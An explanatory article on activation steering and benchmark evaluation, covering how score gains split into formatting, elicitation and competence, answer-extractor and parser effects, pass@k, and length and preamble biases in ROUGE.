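# When steering raises a score: telling better formatting from better answers

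## What can a higher score after steering consist of?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. Depending on the vector, the text may become more cheerful, full of references to weddings, or formatted as a bulleted list. Some vectors also raise the model's score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

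A program computes the score from the model's text, so the score can rise because the model gives better answers, because it has merely started to use a method it could already carry out, or because it gives the same answers as before in a form the program can find. A results table shows the same number in all these cases. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, and mainly from models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

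### What steering adds, and where

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and its values in a given run are called activations. Because layers pass on information by adding to the stream, an outside program can add a vector of its own, which stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

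A direction is a vector in this space of activations. Adding it shifts every activation the same way. Steering is then one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and the number α sets its strength. The weights do not change. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) added a "weddings" vector to the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

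The standard explanation for why adding a vector can have such a specific effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* and find much better support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear, than for a strong version in which all are. So "correct arithmetic" may not have a direction, even though "weddings" does.

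There are three usual ways to obtain v. The simplest is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the mean activations:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) paired requests, such as one for a list of facts about Lionel Messi, with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. Averaging the difference in activations over many requests cancels most of what is particular to each and leaves what the instruction adds. But the steering vector v picks up every average difference between the two sets. If someone subtracts the activations of wrong solutions from those of right ones, and the right ones are also tidier, the vector will contain tidiness too.

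Another way is to train v directly. The weights stay frozen while an optimiser adjusts the vector to lower a loss or raise a reward. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained vectors in base models (models fresh from pretraining) so that those models better predicted the next token of a "thinking" model, one trained further to reason at length before it answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can also supply the training signal. A reward that depends on a scoring program will favour whatever satisfies that program, including layout.

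Finally, v can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. To steer, one uses a single dᵢ as v. But SAE training selects directions that account for variation in the activations, and Venhoff and colleagues point out that these may not be the ones that change behaviour. They used an SAE to sort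 reasoning steps into categories and trained the steering vectors separately.

A related technique, activation patching, replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run, or from another model, to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

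### From a text to a score

In an invented question, Rosa takes two children to a museum, where a child's ticket costs 5 dollars and an adult's costs 8. How much does she pay? The answer is 18, and the benchmark requires it to be boxed with the typesetting command \boxed{}.

The model generates text, and a separate program, the extractor, searches that text for a final answer. A third step compares only what the extractor found with the key, here "18".

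Now suppose the unsteered model adds up the tickets correctly and ends with "so she pays 18 dollars". The extractor looks only for a box and finds none, so the program marks the answer wrong. With a steering vector added, the model does the same sum but ends with \boxed{18}, and the program marks it right. Lyu (2026) gives a real case in *Same Answer, New Box*. On a question about running speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended by stating in plain text that the correct answer was B, while a model trained from it put B in a box. Scoring with an extractor that reads only boxes marked only the second model correct.

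A different model puts its answer in a box even without steering. It immediately answers \boxed{13}, which is the price of one child and one adult. With steering, it writes that two children cost 10 dollars, adds 8 for Rosa, and answers \boxed{18}. It would have done the same without steering if the prompt had asked it to work step by step.

A third, much weaker model fails in all 200 attempts. It still fails when asked for steps, and a person reading its outputs finds no correct answer in any form. With the vector added, the model reaches 18 by valid steps.

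Each of these vectors turns one wrong answer into a right one, and the benchmark gives each the same credit.

### Format, elicitation, competence

The boxed "18" is a format gain. A vector that raises a score this way, by making answers easier for the scorer to find, is a formatting direction. People build such directions on purpose. In four open models with at most 9 billion parameters, Stolfo and colleagues used vectors made from formatting instructions to raise compliance from about 10% to about 30% on prompts that did not contain the instruction.

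Measuring a format gain requires scoring the same outputs in two ways. Strict accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct and in the required format. Lenient accuracy is the share whose stated answer is correct, whatever the format. If steering lifts strict accuracy from 40% to 60% and lenient accuracy from 58% to 62%, the reported gain is 20 points, of which 4 are a gain in stated answers and 16 are format gain. Lyu defines format gain this way for models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training on problems whose answers a program can check, and finds that it can make up most of a reported gain. The same calculation works for a model with and without a steering vector, because it doesn't depend on training. It requires a single lenient extractor that treats both sets of outputs alike and counts an output with no stated answer as wrong.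 Otherwise, lenient accuracy could rise because the extractor skipped hard questions.

The gain that remains after this subtraction may be an elicitation gain rather than a gain in competence, meaning that the model more often uses a procedure it could already carry out. Suppose a model works step by step in 5% of its attempts and is right in 90% of those, while in the other 95% it guesses and is right 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 14%. A vector that raises the share of worked attempts to 80% lifts accuracy to 74%, although the model is no better at arithmetic than it was. Even the most lenient extractor would still show this 60-point gain.

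Gains of this kind are probably common. Turner and colleagues use the term "elicitation overhang" for abilities a model has that nobody has found a way to bring out, and they cite the large improvements from asking for step-by-step reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They had base models solve mathematics problems while a thinking model's activations determined when to add a vector for a particular kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. These hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, and about 11% when it was trained on a stronger model's written solutions. The figures are averages over four pairs of each kind, with models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. I think this is good evidence that the base models already had most of the steps that the reinforcement-learned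 models use. It is weaker evidence about what a vector can do by itself, because the timing came from the thinking model.

Other papers also use two categories but divide them differently. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) separates teaching from elicitation in fine-tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples and search from those it cannot. They count format control as elicitation, which suits their purpose because a base model can usually box its answers too. But for interpreting a benchmark score, this grouping obscures whether the model gives more correct answers per attempt, which it does when it stops guessing but not when it starts boxing its answers.

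The remaining possibility is a competence direction, which yields correct answers that the model does not reach without it, even with format help and many attempts. The vector need not contain the missing knowledge. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that can write eloquently and can write mathematics, but that no prompt will get to do both, because its training text never combined them. A vector that activated both abilities at once would let the model produce new outputs using abilities it already had.

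### Many attempts: pass@k

"Does not reach" needs a number, and the usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Generate n samples for a question, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

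then average over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n samples, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that a random batch of k contains no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 67% here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The estimator does assume independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it is no use with a model that always picks its likeliest next token and produces the same text every time.

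A model can solve far more problems with many attempts than with one. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. In the invented example above, the model that mostly guesses produces a correct worked solution in 4.5% of attempts, but 100 attempts will include at least one about 99% of the time. The model can already produce such solutions, so a vector that makes them routine has not extended what it can solve.

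In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k at large k in this way to compare RLVR-trained models with their base models. They had to account for lucky guesses, because blind guessing on a four-option question gets pass@16 to 99%. Even when answers are free-form numbers, a faulty derivation sometimes produces the right one, so they manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 questions they checked.

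The extractor matters here as well. A model that never writes a box scores zero at every k if the extractor reads only boxes, so a test of competence needs pass@k with lenient scoring. The three kinds of gain then leave different traces:

| Gain | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy, one attempt | Lenient pass@k, large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | rises | unchanged | unchanged |
| Elicitation | rises | rises | roughly unchanged |
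| Competence | rises | rises | rises |

A format gain should also come with a higher extraction rate, which is the share of outputs in which the benchmark's extractor finds any answer. If the gain comes from elicitation, simply asking the model to work step by step, or including a few worked examples in the prompt, should recover much of it without the vector.

Competence is the hardest to establish, because the evidence for it is that no correct answer was found among the unsteered model's samples. Zero correct answers in 200 samples is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%, and a model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Any claim of competence therefore has to state the unsteered model's sampling budget and prompts, and someone has to read the steered model's reasoning and confirm that it is sound. One vector can also produce all three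 gains on different questions, so scores have to be compared question by question as well as in total.

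## How much can accuracy change when the answers do not?

The best measurements of format gain compare models before and after training, not with and without a steering vector. In these comparisons, formatting accounts for anywhere from almost none of the reported gain to most of it. The effect may well be a different size with steering.

### One set of outputs, two extractors

Lyu tested seven pairs of publicly released models. Each pair consists of a base model and a model that its developers trained from it by RLVR, with no other training in between. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks. The training had rewarded correct mathematics, so the interesting benchmarks were the three that test other things. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. Developers cite gains on such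 benchmarks as a sign that what a model learned from mathematics transfers.

Lyu scored the same outputs repeatedly. Some scores came from extractors copied out of public evaluation and training code. Another came from a fixed extractor written for the study, which accepts an answer in a box or in plain text and applies the same rules to both models. The definitions are:

reported gain = acc(trained, copied) − acc(base, copied)

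fixed gain = acc(trained, fixed) − acc(base, fixed)

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

Here acc(trained, copied) is the trained model's accuracy according to the copied extractor, and the other terms are defined the same way. To combine several comparisons, Lyu divides the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains. A comparison with a reported gain near zero then has little influence, even though its own ratio could be almost anything.

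These formulas also apply to steering, with the steered model in place of the trained one. On an invented benchmark of 500 questions, the unsteered model gets 200 right in a form that the copied extractor can read, 150 right in a form that it can't, and 150 wrong. With the vector added, the counts are 300, 60 and 140. Accuracy measured with the copied extractor rises from 40% to 60%, a reported gain of 20 points. The fixed extractor reads both forms, so it counts 350 right answers before steering and 360 after, or 70% and 72%. The fixed gain is 2 points, the format gain is 18, and the format share is 90%. The format gain also equals the fall in right but unread answers, from 150 to 60, divided by 500.

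The comparison now depends on the fixed extractor. Lyu's extractor looks for an option letter alone in a box, after "the answer is", after "Answer:", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it counts the output as wrong without inferring an answer from stray capital letters. In the comparisons behind the main result, it found answers in similar shares of outputs, 87% for the base models and 88% for the trained models.

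Lyu defines a comparison as one pair of models on one benchmark with one prompt, scored by one copied extractor. A format share means little if there is no gain to divide or if the fixed extractor can't read one of the models' outputs. Lyu therefore kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, in which the fixed extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's outputs and at similar rates. That left 46 comparisons on the three benchmarks, from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Across the pooled comparisons, 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The 95% interval of 77% to 87% accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of models. Including every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

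The explanation is that the trained models box their answers more often. When the fixed extractor found an answer in an output on these kinds of questions, the output contained a box 27% of the time for the base models and 58% for the trained models. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence. On two mathematics benchmarks, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their answers, and extractors that read only boxes gave almost the same gain as the fixed one. So the base models already boxed their answers to mathematics problems, and RLVR seems to have extended this to other subjects. Asking for a box in the prompt makes the base models use one more often, and the format share falls, but only from 86% to 79%.

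Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so it might misread responses from base and trained models at different rates. To check this, two of Anthropic's Claude language models read 2,720 of the responses, and a third settled their disagreements. They saw one response at a time with its question, but not the answer key or which model wrote the response. The format share was 77% when scored by their readings. Where the fixed extractor had found a letter, the readers found the same letter 98.6% of the time. The difference between the two scorings came from responses in which the extractor found no letter. The readers found the right answer in 52% of these responses from trained models and 39% of those from base models, so the extractor slightly underrates the trained models.

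Lyu had set in advance how small the difference between readers and extractor must be to count as agreement, and by that rule this check was inconclusive. The estimated difference was about 5 points, with an interval that included both zero and values above 10. No person has read the responses. Still, the main finding would hold if the share were 77%.

Measured gains on identical outputs depend heavily on which copied extractor is used. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, RLVR gained 30.6 points with two extractors that look for a box, but only 1.0 with one that also picks up letters from the text. It lost 1.8 points with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", a format that neither of Lyu's prompts specifies. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains differed by a median of 15 points. Part of that spread comes from using extractors with prompts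 they were not made for. Without the two extractors that look for "Answer:", the median is about 10.

The fixed extractor measured a gain of 9.8 points on those ARC-Challenge outputs, which is probably still too high. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of the 56, another extractor found the right answer, usually in an option the model had copied out in full on its own line. On a sample of 80 questions, the Claude readers scored both models at exactly 90%.

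Extractors can also award points by accident. One of the copied programs returns the entire response when it finds no box. Lyu's scoring compares only the first character with the key, so a response that opens with "Answer" counts as choosing option A. This gave credit to 7% of the base models' outputs on these benchmarks and 5% of the trained models'. The program's own developers apply it only to text inside answer tags, where the problem doesn't come up.

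### Where the share is much smaller

The 82% figure comes from a few 7-billion-parameter models tested with particular prompts and extractors, and it changes if any of these change.

Lyu ran the same analysis on Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, another RLVR recipe. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval from about −19% to 20%. When told to box its answer, the 32B base model did so in 99% of its outputs, so box-reading extractors missed almost nothing. Without that instruction, the trained model boxed only 15% of its outputs, so it gained little from boxing. Lyu had written beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But the pair also differs from the others in training recipe and in the laboratory that trained it, and one pair can't separate those effects from the effect of size. The share also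 rises to 44% when one of the extractors runs without its last step, which searches the text for a letter.

Before adding a steering vector, it is probably useful to check whether the unsteered model already writes its answers where the extractor looks. If it does, better formatting can add little to its accuracy score.

The prompt matters as much. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MMLU, Lyu replaced the models' default system message with a request for a boxed letter, and the format share came out at 31%. Under the two main prompts it was 88% and 86% for the same models and benchmark. The reason is instructive. The fixed extractor came up empty on 45% of the base model's outputs, compared with 24% of the trained model's. Where the extractor did find an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate:

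base: 54.8% read × 55.8% right = 30.6%

trained: 75.8% read × 56.7% right = 43.0%

The fixed gain is 12.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from the trained model stating an answer more often. The format share doesn't count this as format, because when a response states no answer, the fixed extractor can't find one either. A user who needs an answer is better off with the trained model, but the answers it gives are hardly more reliable. A steering vector that only made a model finish before it ran out of tokens would produce the same pattern. A lenient score should therefore be reported with its own extraction rate.

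Format gain is smaller when the extractor reads more of the base model's text. On most of these benchmarks, the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math looks for a box first and then falls back on letters in the text. Format gain made up 56% of the gain on its comparisons, compared with 85% and 83% for the two extractors that look only for a box. Those two account for 89% of the reported gain behind the headline figure of 82%. Leaving both out reduces the format share to 63%, on just 11 comparisons. Lyu chose to use the box-first extractors on these benchmarks, which the extractors' own repositories don't do. The 82% therefore describes what happens when a program made for mathematics answers is used on a multiple-choice exam. People do reuse evaluation code this way, but there are other ways to run MMLU.

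The study also does not separate any published gain into better formatting and better answers. SimpleRL-Zoo, the release that supplied most of the trained models, reported that RLVR raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. On Lyu's outputs with the prompt that asks for a box, the fixed extractor gives 53.6% for the base model and 57.4% for the trained model, while a box-only extractor gives 24.0% and 55.8%. The three scores for the trained model are close, but those for the base model differ widely. Missed base-model answers in the published evaluation could explain its lower score, but the prompts, questions and sampling also differed, and any of these could have caused the difference. Lyu also examined how 18 recent releases obtained their multiple-choice results outside the training domain. Of 17 such results, 13 came from extracting answers from generated text, so those evaluations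 could also have missed answers, but how often they did is unknown.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had raised a similar suspicion in a 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. According to Lyu's summary, they compared the base-model accuracies in seven reinforcement-learning papers with official figures for the same models and found that most of the papers had understated them. They named answer format and parsing among the causes and asked researchers to release their individual outputs. An understated baseline inflates the gain whatever the cause, but without the outputs nobody can work out how much of the gain is due to format.

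A fixed extractor can also badly mismeasure a change in accuracy. In a pilot with 100 questions on a pair based on Llama-3.1-8B, RLVR moved answers away from the places that Lyu's extractor searches, and the extractor measured a 19-point loss. Among the outputs it could parse, though, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%. A box-only extractor measured no change because neither model wrote boxes, and another copied extractor measured a 5-point gain. The main result includes only pairs with similar extraction rates, so it excludes this one. Without that requirement, using the same extractor for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison.

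### New parsers for old outputs

Correcting a parser (another name for an extractor) is an even simpler test, because it needs only one model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*FAER*, 2026) studied which of a model's own solutions make good training data. None of their methods beat the untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, but they noticed that their parser was rejecting right answers for reasons such as a leftover marker inside the box.

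They wrote a more tolerant parser, which takes the last number after the marker "####", or the last number in the response if there is no marker. They tested it on 512 fresh GSM8K problems, with the analysis fixed in advance. The old parser found an answer in 453 of the outputs and marked 396 right, or 77.3%. The new one found an answer in all 512 and marked 439 right, or 85.7%. It changed the marking of 43 outputs from wrong to right and of none from right to wrong. A parser that always returns a number can occasionally be right by luck, but this is much rarer with free-form numbers than with four options, so most of the 8.4-point gain must come from answers the model had already given.

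A steering vector that made the same model write its answers in the format the old parser accepted could have raised accuracy by as much as that without improving any of the answers.

Choosing the option to which a model assigns the highest probability requires no parser, so the score has no format gain from extraction, but it can miss the effects of steering. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured how much steering reduces accuracy, at first by scoring MMLU from a single pass through the model. Their vector acted only at the last token position, and the score hardly moved however strong they made it. When they applied a vector at every position as a check, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K with written-out solutions, which required a parser but let the vector act again at each new token.

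Bhandari and Wade's main experiment pushed three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards a chosen sentiment. They ran each model with 16-bit weights, and again with the weights quantized to 8 bits and to 4 bits to save memory. Their first parser missed some solutions that ended in a bare number, so they corrected it, re-scored the stored outputs of all 45 runs and reviewed every change. The correction changed the scores of 1,644 items, all from wrong to right.

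With about 200 questions at each of several steering strengths per run, this is only a few per cent of the scores. But the errors would have excluded one Llama run from the analysis under their rules, because it seemed to lose more than 10 points of accuracy at every level of effect they tried. It passed after the correction. Here the parser exaggerated the damage from steering, whereas in Lyu's study extractors exaggerated the benefit of training. The direction of the error depends on which condition produces more answers that the program can't read, so a lenient second score can make a vector look better or worse. Studies of steered models use a strict and a lenient grader for the same purpose.

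An extractor can go wrong in many more places when it processes the long outputs of reasoning (or "thinking") models. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied several extraction rules to the outputs of five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15% with a rule that requires an exact phrase, 47% with one that looks for a letter in brackets, and 68% with one that accepts many ways of saying that an option is correct. The evaluation toolkit's own rule for this benchmark gave 72%.

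The rules don't penalise all models equally, so they can reverse a ranking. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 33% under a flexible rule from the same toolkit, while an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 85%. Under a rule that recognises more phrasings, the large model scored 90% and the small one 83%. A steered and an unsteered model may differ less in style than two separately trained models, but a difference in the one feature that the rule checks is enough to distort the comparison.

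To avoid hand-written rules, Jo and colleagues propose giving the model its own output again, followed by "Answer:", and taking what it writes next as its answer. On MMLU, this method beat the best rule by 1 to 5 points for every model. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the best rule had not done. When people checked cases where the two methods disagreed, they agreed with the regenerated answer far more often.

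But regeneration can supply an answer when the original reasoning never reached one, and the model used for it can add knowledge of its own. On outputs from the weakest model in the study, regeneration by that same model gave 68.8%, while regeneration by Qwen3-8B gave 72.5%. The paper sensibly recommends using the model under test. With steering, the evaluator must also choose whether to leave the vector on during the second call, which could change the answers.

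### Following each question

Re-scoring is cleanest when the text stays fixed, but asking for a particular format changes the text. Hu and colleagues also ran their 512 problems with an added instruction to end with "####" and a number. The instruction raised accuracy from 77.3% to 84.6% under the old parser, but under the new one accuracy fell slightly, from 85.7% to 85.0%. The whole apparent gain therefore came from formatting.

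The instruction changed more than the last line. In an earlier run on 64 problems, it changed the final answer to a quarter of them and cut the average response from 269 tokens to 207. Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

A steering vector changes the text too. In the invented benchmark above, the fixed gain was 2 points, or ten more right answers out of 500. Those totals are compatible with the following movements, among many others:

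| Before steering | After: right, readable | After: right, unread | After: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, readable | 180 | 5 | 15 | 200 |
| Right, unread | 95 | 45 | 10 | 150 |
| Wrong | 25 | 10 | 115 | 150 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 140 | 500 |

Most of the reported gain comes from 95 answers that were already right and became readable. Another 35 answers went from wrong to right, and 25 went from right to wrong. If steering were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur about one time in four, so this is no evidence that the vector helps. The totals and the 90% format share would be the same if steering had corrected ten answers and spoiled none. That would be quite good evidence of a small benefit, because ten changes would all go the same way by chance only about once in 500 times.

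Researchers first did this sort of accounting for prompts. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, asked why a model does better at classification when the prompt includes a few solved examples. They sorted each output into one of three groups. It could name a label outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when the only choices are positive and negative. It could name a permitted label in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment". Or it could be readable. With N questions in all, they divided the gain from examples into three parts:

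label space = (right answers gained by moving from outside the set to readable − right answers lost by moving back) / N

label format = (right answers gained by moving from an unrecognised form to readable − right answers lost by moving back) / N

discrimination = (readable answers that went from wrong to right − readable answers that went from right to wrong) / N

They tested four models on nine datasets, with five randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The label-space and label-format parts were positive in every case and accounted for much of the gain. The discrimination part varied widely, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. The examples corrected many wrong answers but made a similar number of correct ones wrong. For most of the models, a prompt that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as the examples, and adding examples to that prompt helped little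 more.

Two variations tested by Long and colleagues support this account. When they gave the examples wrong labels, discrimination dropped sharply, but the number of outputs that became readable barely changed. When they chose examples that resembled the question, discrimination improved greatly. So a few examples can do more than teach a format if they are relevant.

These models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, and current ones follow instructions far better. The categories also don't match format gain exactly. A model that answers "neutral" has given a different answer, not the right answer in an awkward form. If examples make it correctly say "positive", the fixed gain rises. Only the label-format part resembles the boxed answers in Lyu's study, and even there the formula checks whether the answer is right after the change, not what the awkward version meant.

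Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, applied a similar division to self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and may revise it, with no hint as to whether it was right. Their split depends on whether the extractor can read the first answer, the revised answer, or both:

total gain = content + recovered − lost

Content is the share of questions on which both answers are readable and the model went from wrong to right, minus the share on which both are readable and it went from right to wrong. Recovered is the share on which only the revised answer is readable and it is right. Lost is the share on which only the first answer is readable and it is right. Unreadable answers count as wrong, as in ordinary scoring, so the change in accuracy is exactly content plus recovered minus lost.

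Revision seemed to raise a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 points came from changes in content. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the apparent gain was 10.5 points, with 0.0 from content. The main study covered 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the change in accuracy due to format was typically 5.5 points larger than the change due to content.

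The format part can also make revision look harmful. Under an earlier set of prompts, models often ran out of tokens before finishing their revised answers, and revision lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points. With repaired prompts, revision raised it by 1.0 point. Almost all of this difference was in the format part. However, for the smallest model on ARC-Challenge, the content part that remains after subtracting the format part also changed, from +4.4 points to −4.7. The +4.4 may mean very little, because the old extractor misread so many answers on that benchmark.

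The split can credit formatting with too much of the improvement, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the first answer is unreadable and the revised one is right, the split counts the whole improvement as format, even though the model may also have changed its answer. In the steering table, this would mean grouping some of the 25 answers that really were wrong with the 95 that were right all along.

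To examine the difference, they kept the text of both answers, added a short phrase asking for the final answer, and let the model produce only an option letter or, on GSM8K, a number, which made every answer readable. Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the content part. The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, and the 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 10.5 to 4.8.

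Format explains more than half of these two gains, but perhaps not all. The rest could be real corrections among the answers that the extractor couldn't read at first, or it could come from the extra request, which gives the model another chance to reach an answer. The data fit both explanations, and the same ambiguity would affect a steering study that forced its outputs into the required format before scoring them.

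Steering clearly had some real effects on the content of answers. The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters often changed readable answers, which lowered their scores by 2 to 5 points in five of six cases. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models gained slightly on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

Chen and colleagues also tried two much larger models, one with 550 billion parameters. Revision raised accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, and the content part was exactly zero in all five combinations of model and task. In four of the five, so many answers were unreadable that the results failed the study's quality check, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. But the results still count against reading Lyu's 32B result as a sign that format gains disappear in larger models.

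## What raises ROUGE besides a better text?

Because a summary has no final answer to extract, a program usually counts the words that the model's output shares with a reference summary written by a person. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the standard set of these counts. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that every paper introducing a summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. The program scores everything the model writes, including any greeting or afterthought.

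### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each comes in three versions:

precision = matches / units in the output

recall = matches / units in the reference

F1 = 2 × matches / (units in the output + units in the reference)

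The units are word pairs for ROUGE-2 and words for the other two. A word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference.

Take an invented reference, "the council approved the new bridge", and four possible outputs:

| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, here is a summary of the article: the council approved the bridge | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| the council approved the bridge | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
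| the council rejected the new bridge | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| councillors have backed plans for another crossing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top output has 13 words and the reference has 6. Five words match, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 10/19, or 0.53. Removing the preamble leaves the same summary in 5 words, all of which match, and F1 rises to 10/11, or 0.91. A steering vector that only removed the preamble would therefore raise the score by 38 points here. If it also made the model include the word "new", the score would reach 1.0, but only 9 of the 47 points gained would come from a change to the summary itself.

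Recall is 5/6 with or without the preamble. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) notes that ROUGE began as a recall measure and that precision was added later. Scoring on recall alone removes the preamble's effect, but it also means there is no penalty for longer outputs.

The other two outputs show how little the score depends on meaning. Reversing the council's decision lowers the score less than adding a polite opening does, and a fair paraphrase scores zero. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, analysed which words such metrics match and concluded that the scores largely can't be read as measuring how much information two summaries share.

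### Length, copying and style

F1, which was meant to stop long summaries from winning automatically, does so only beyond a certain length. Adding a word raises F1 on average whenever the chance of a new match exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, that chance must exceed 20%, which words like "the" and "of" can often do while the output is short. As the output grows, the easy matches run out and extra words start to lower F1.

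Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, measured this curve on news articles. F1 rose steeply with length and then declined slowly, and summaries longer than about 100 words gained nothing. Even sentences picked at random from the article scored 24.5 at an average of 43 words and 29.6 at 85 words, a gain of five points from length alone. The best length for headlines is much shorter. In *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020), copying the first words of a sentence worked best at about 18 words, scoring 4.2 points above the usual 8-word baseline.

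A longer summary can raise ROUGE without being better. *Length Does Matter* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2023) shuffled summaries among articles and scored each against the wrong reference, so that longer summaries couldn't score higher by being better. ROUGE-1 still rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points for every ten-percentile increase in length, depending on the dataset. BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model, fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Reporting BERTScore alongside ROUGE therefore adds a different length bias rather than cancelling the one in ROUGE.

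A vector can therefore raise ROUGE by lengthening or shortening outputs towards the best-scoring length. Stopping earlier can help just as dropping a preamble does, because eight irrelevant words after the council summary lower the score exactly as much as eight before it.

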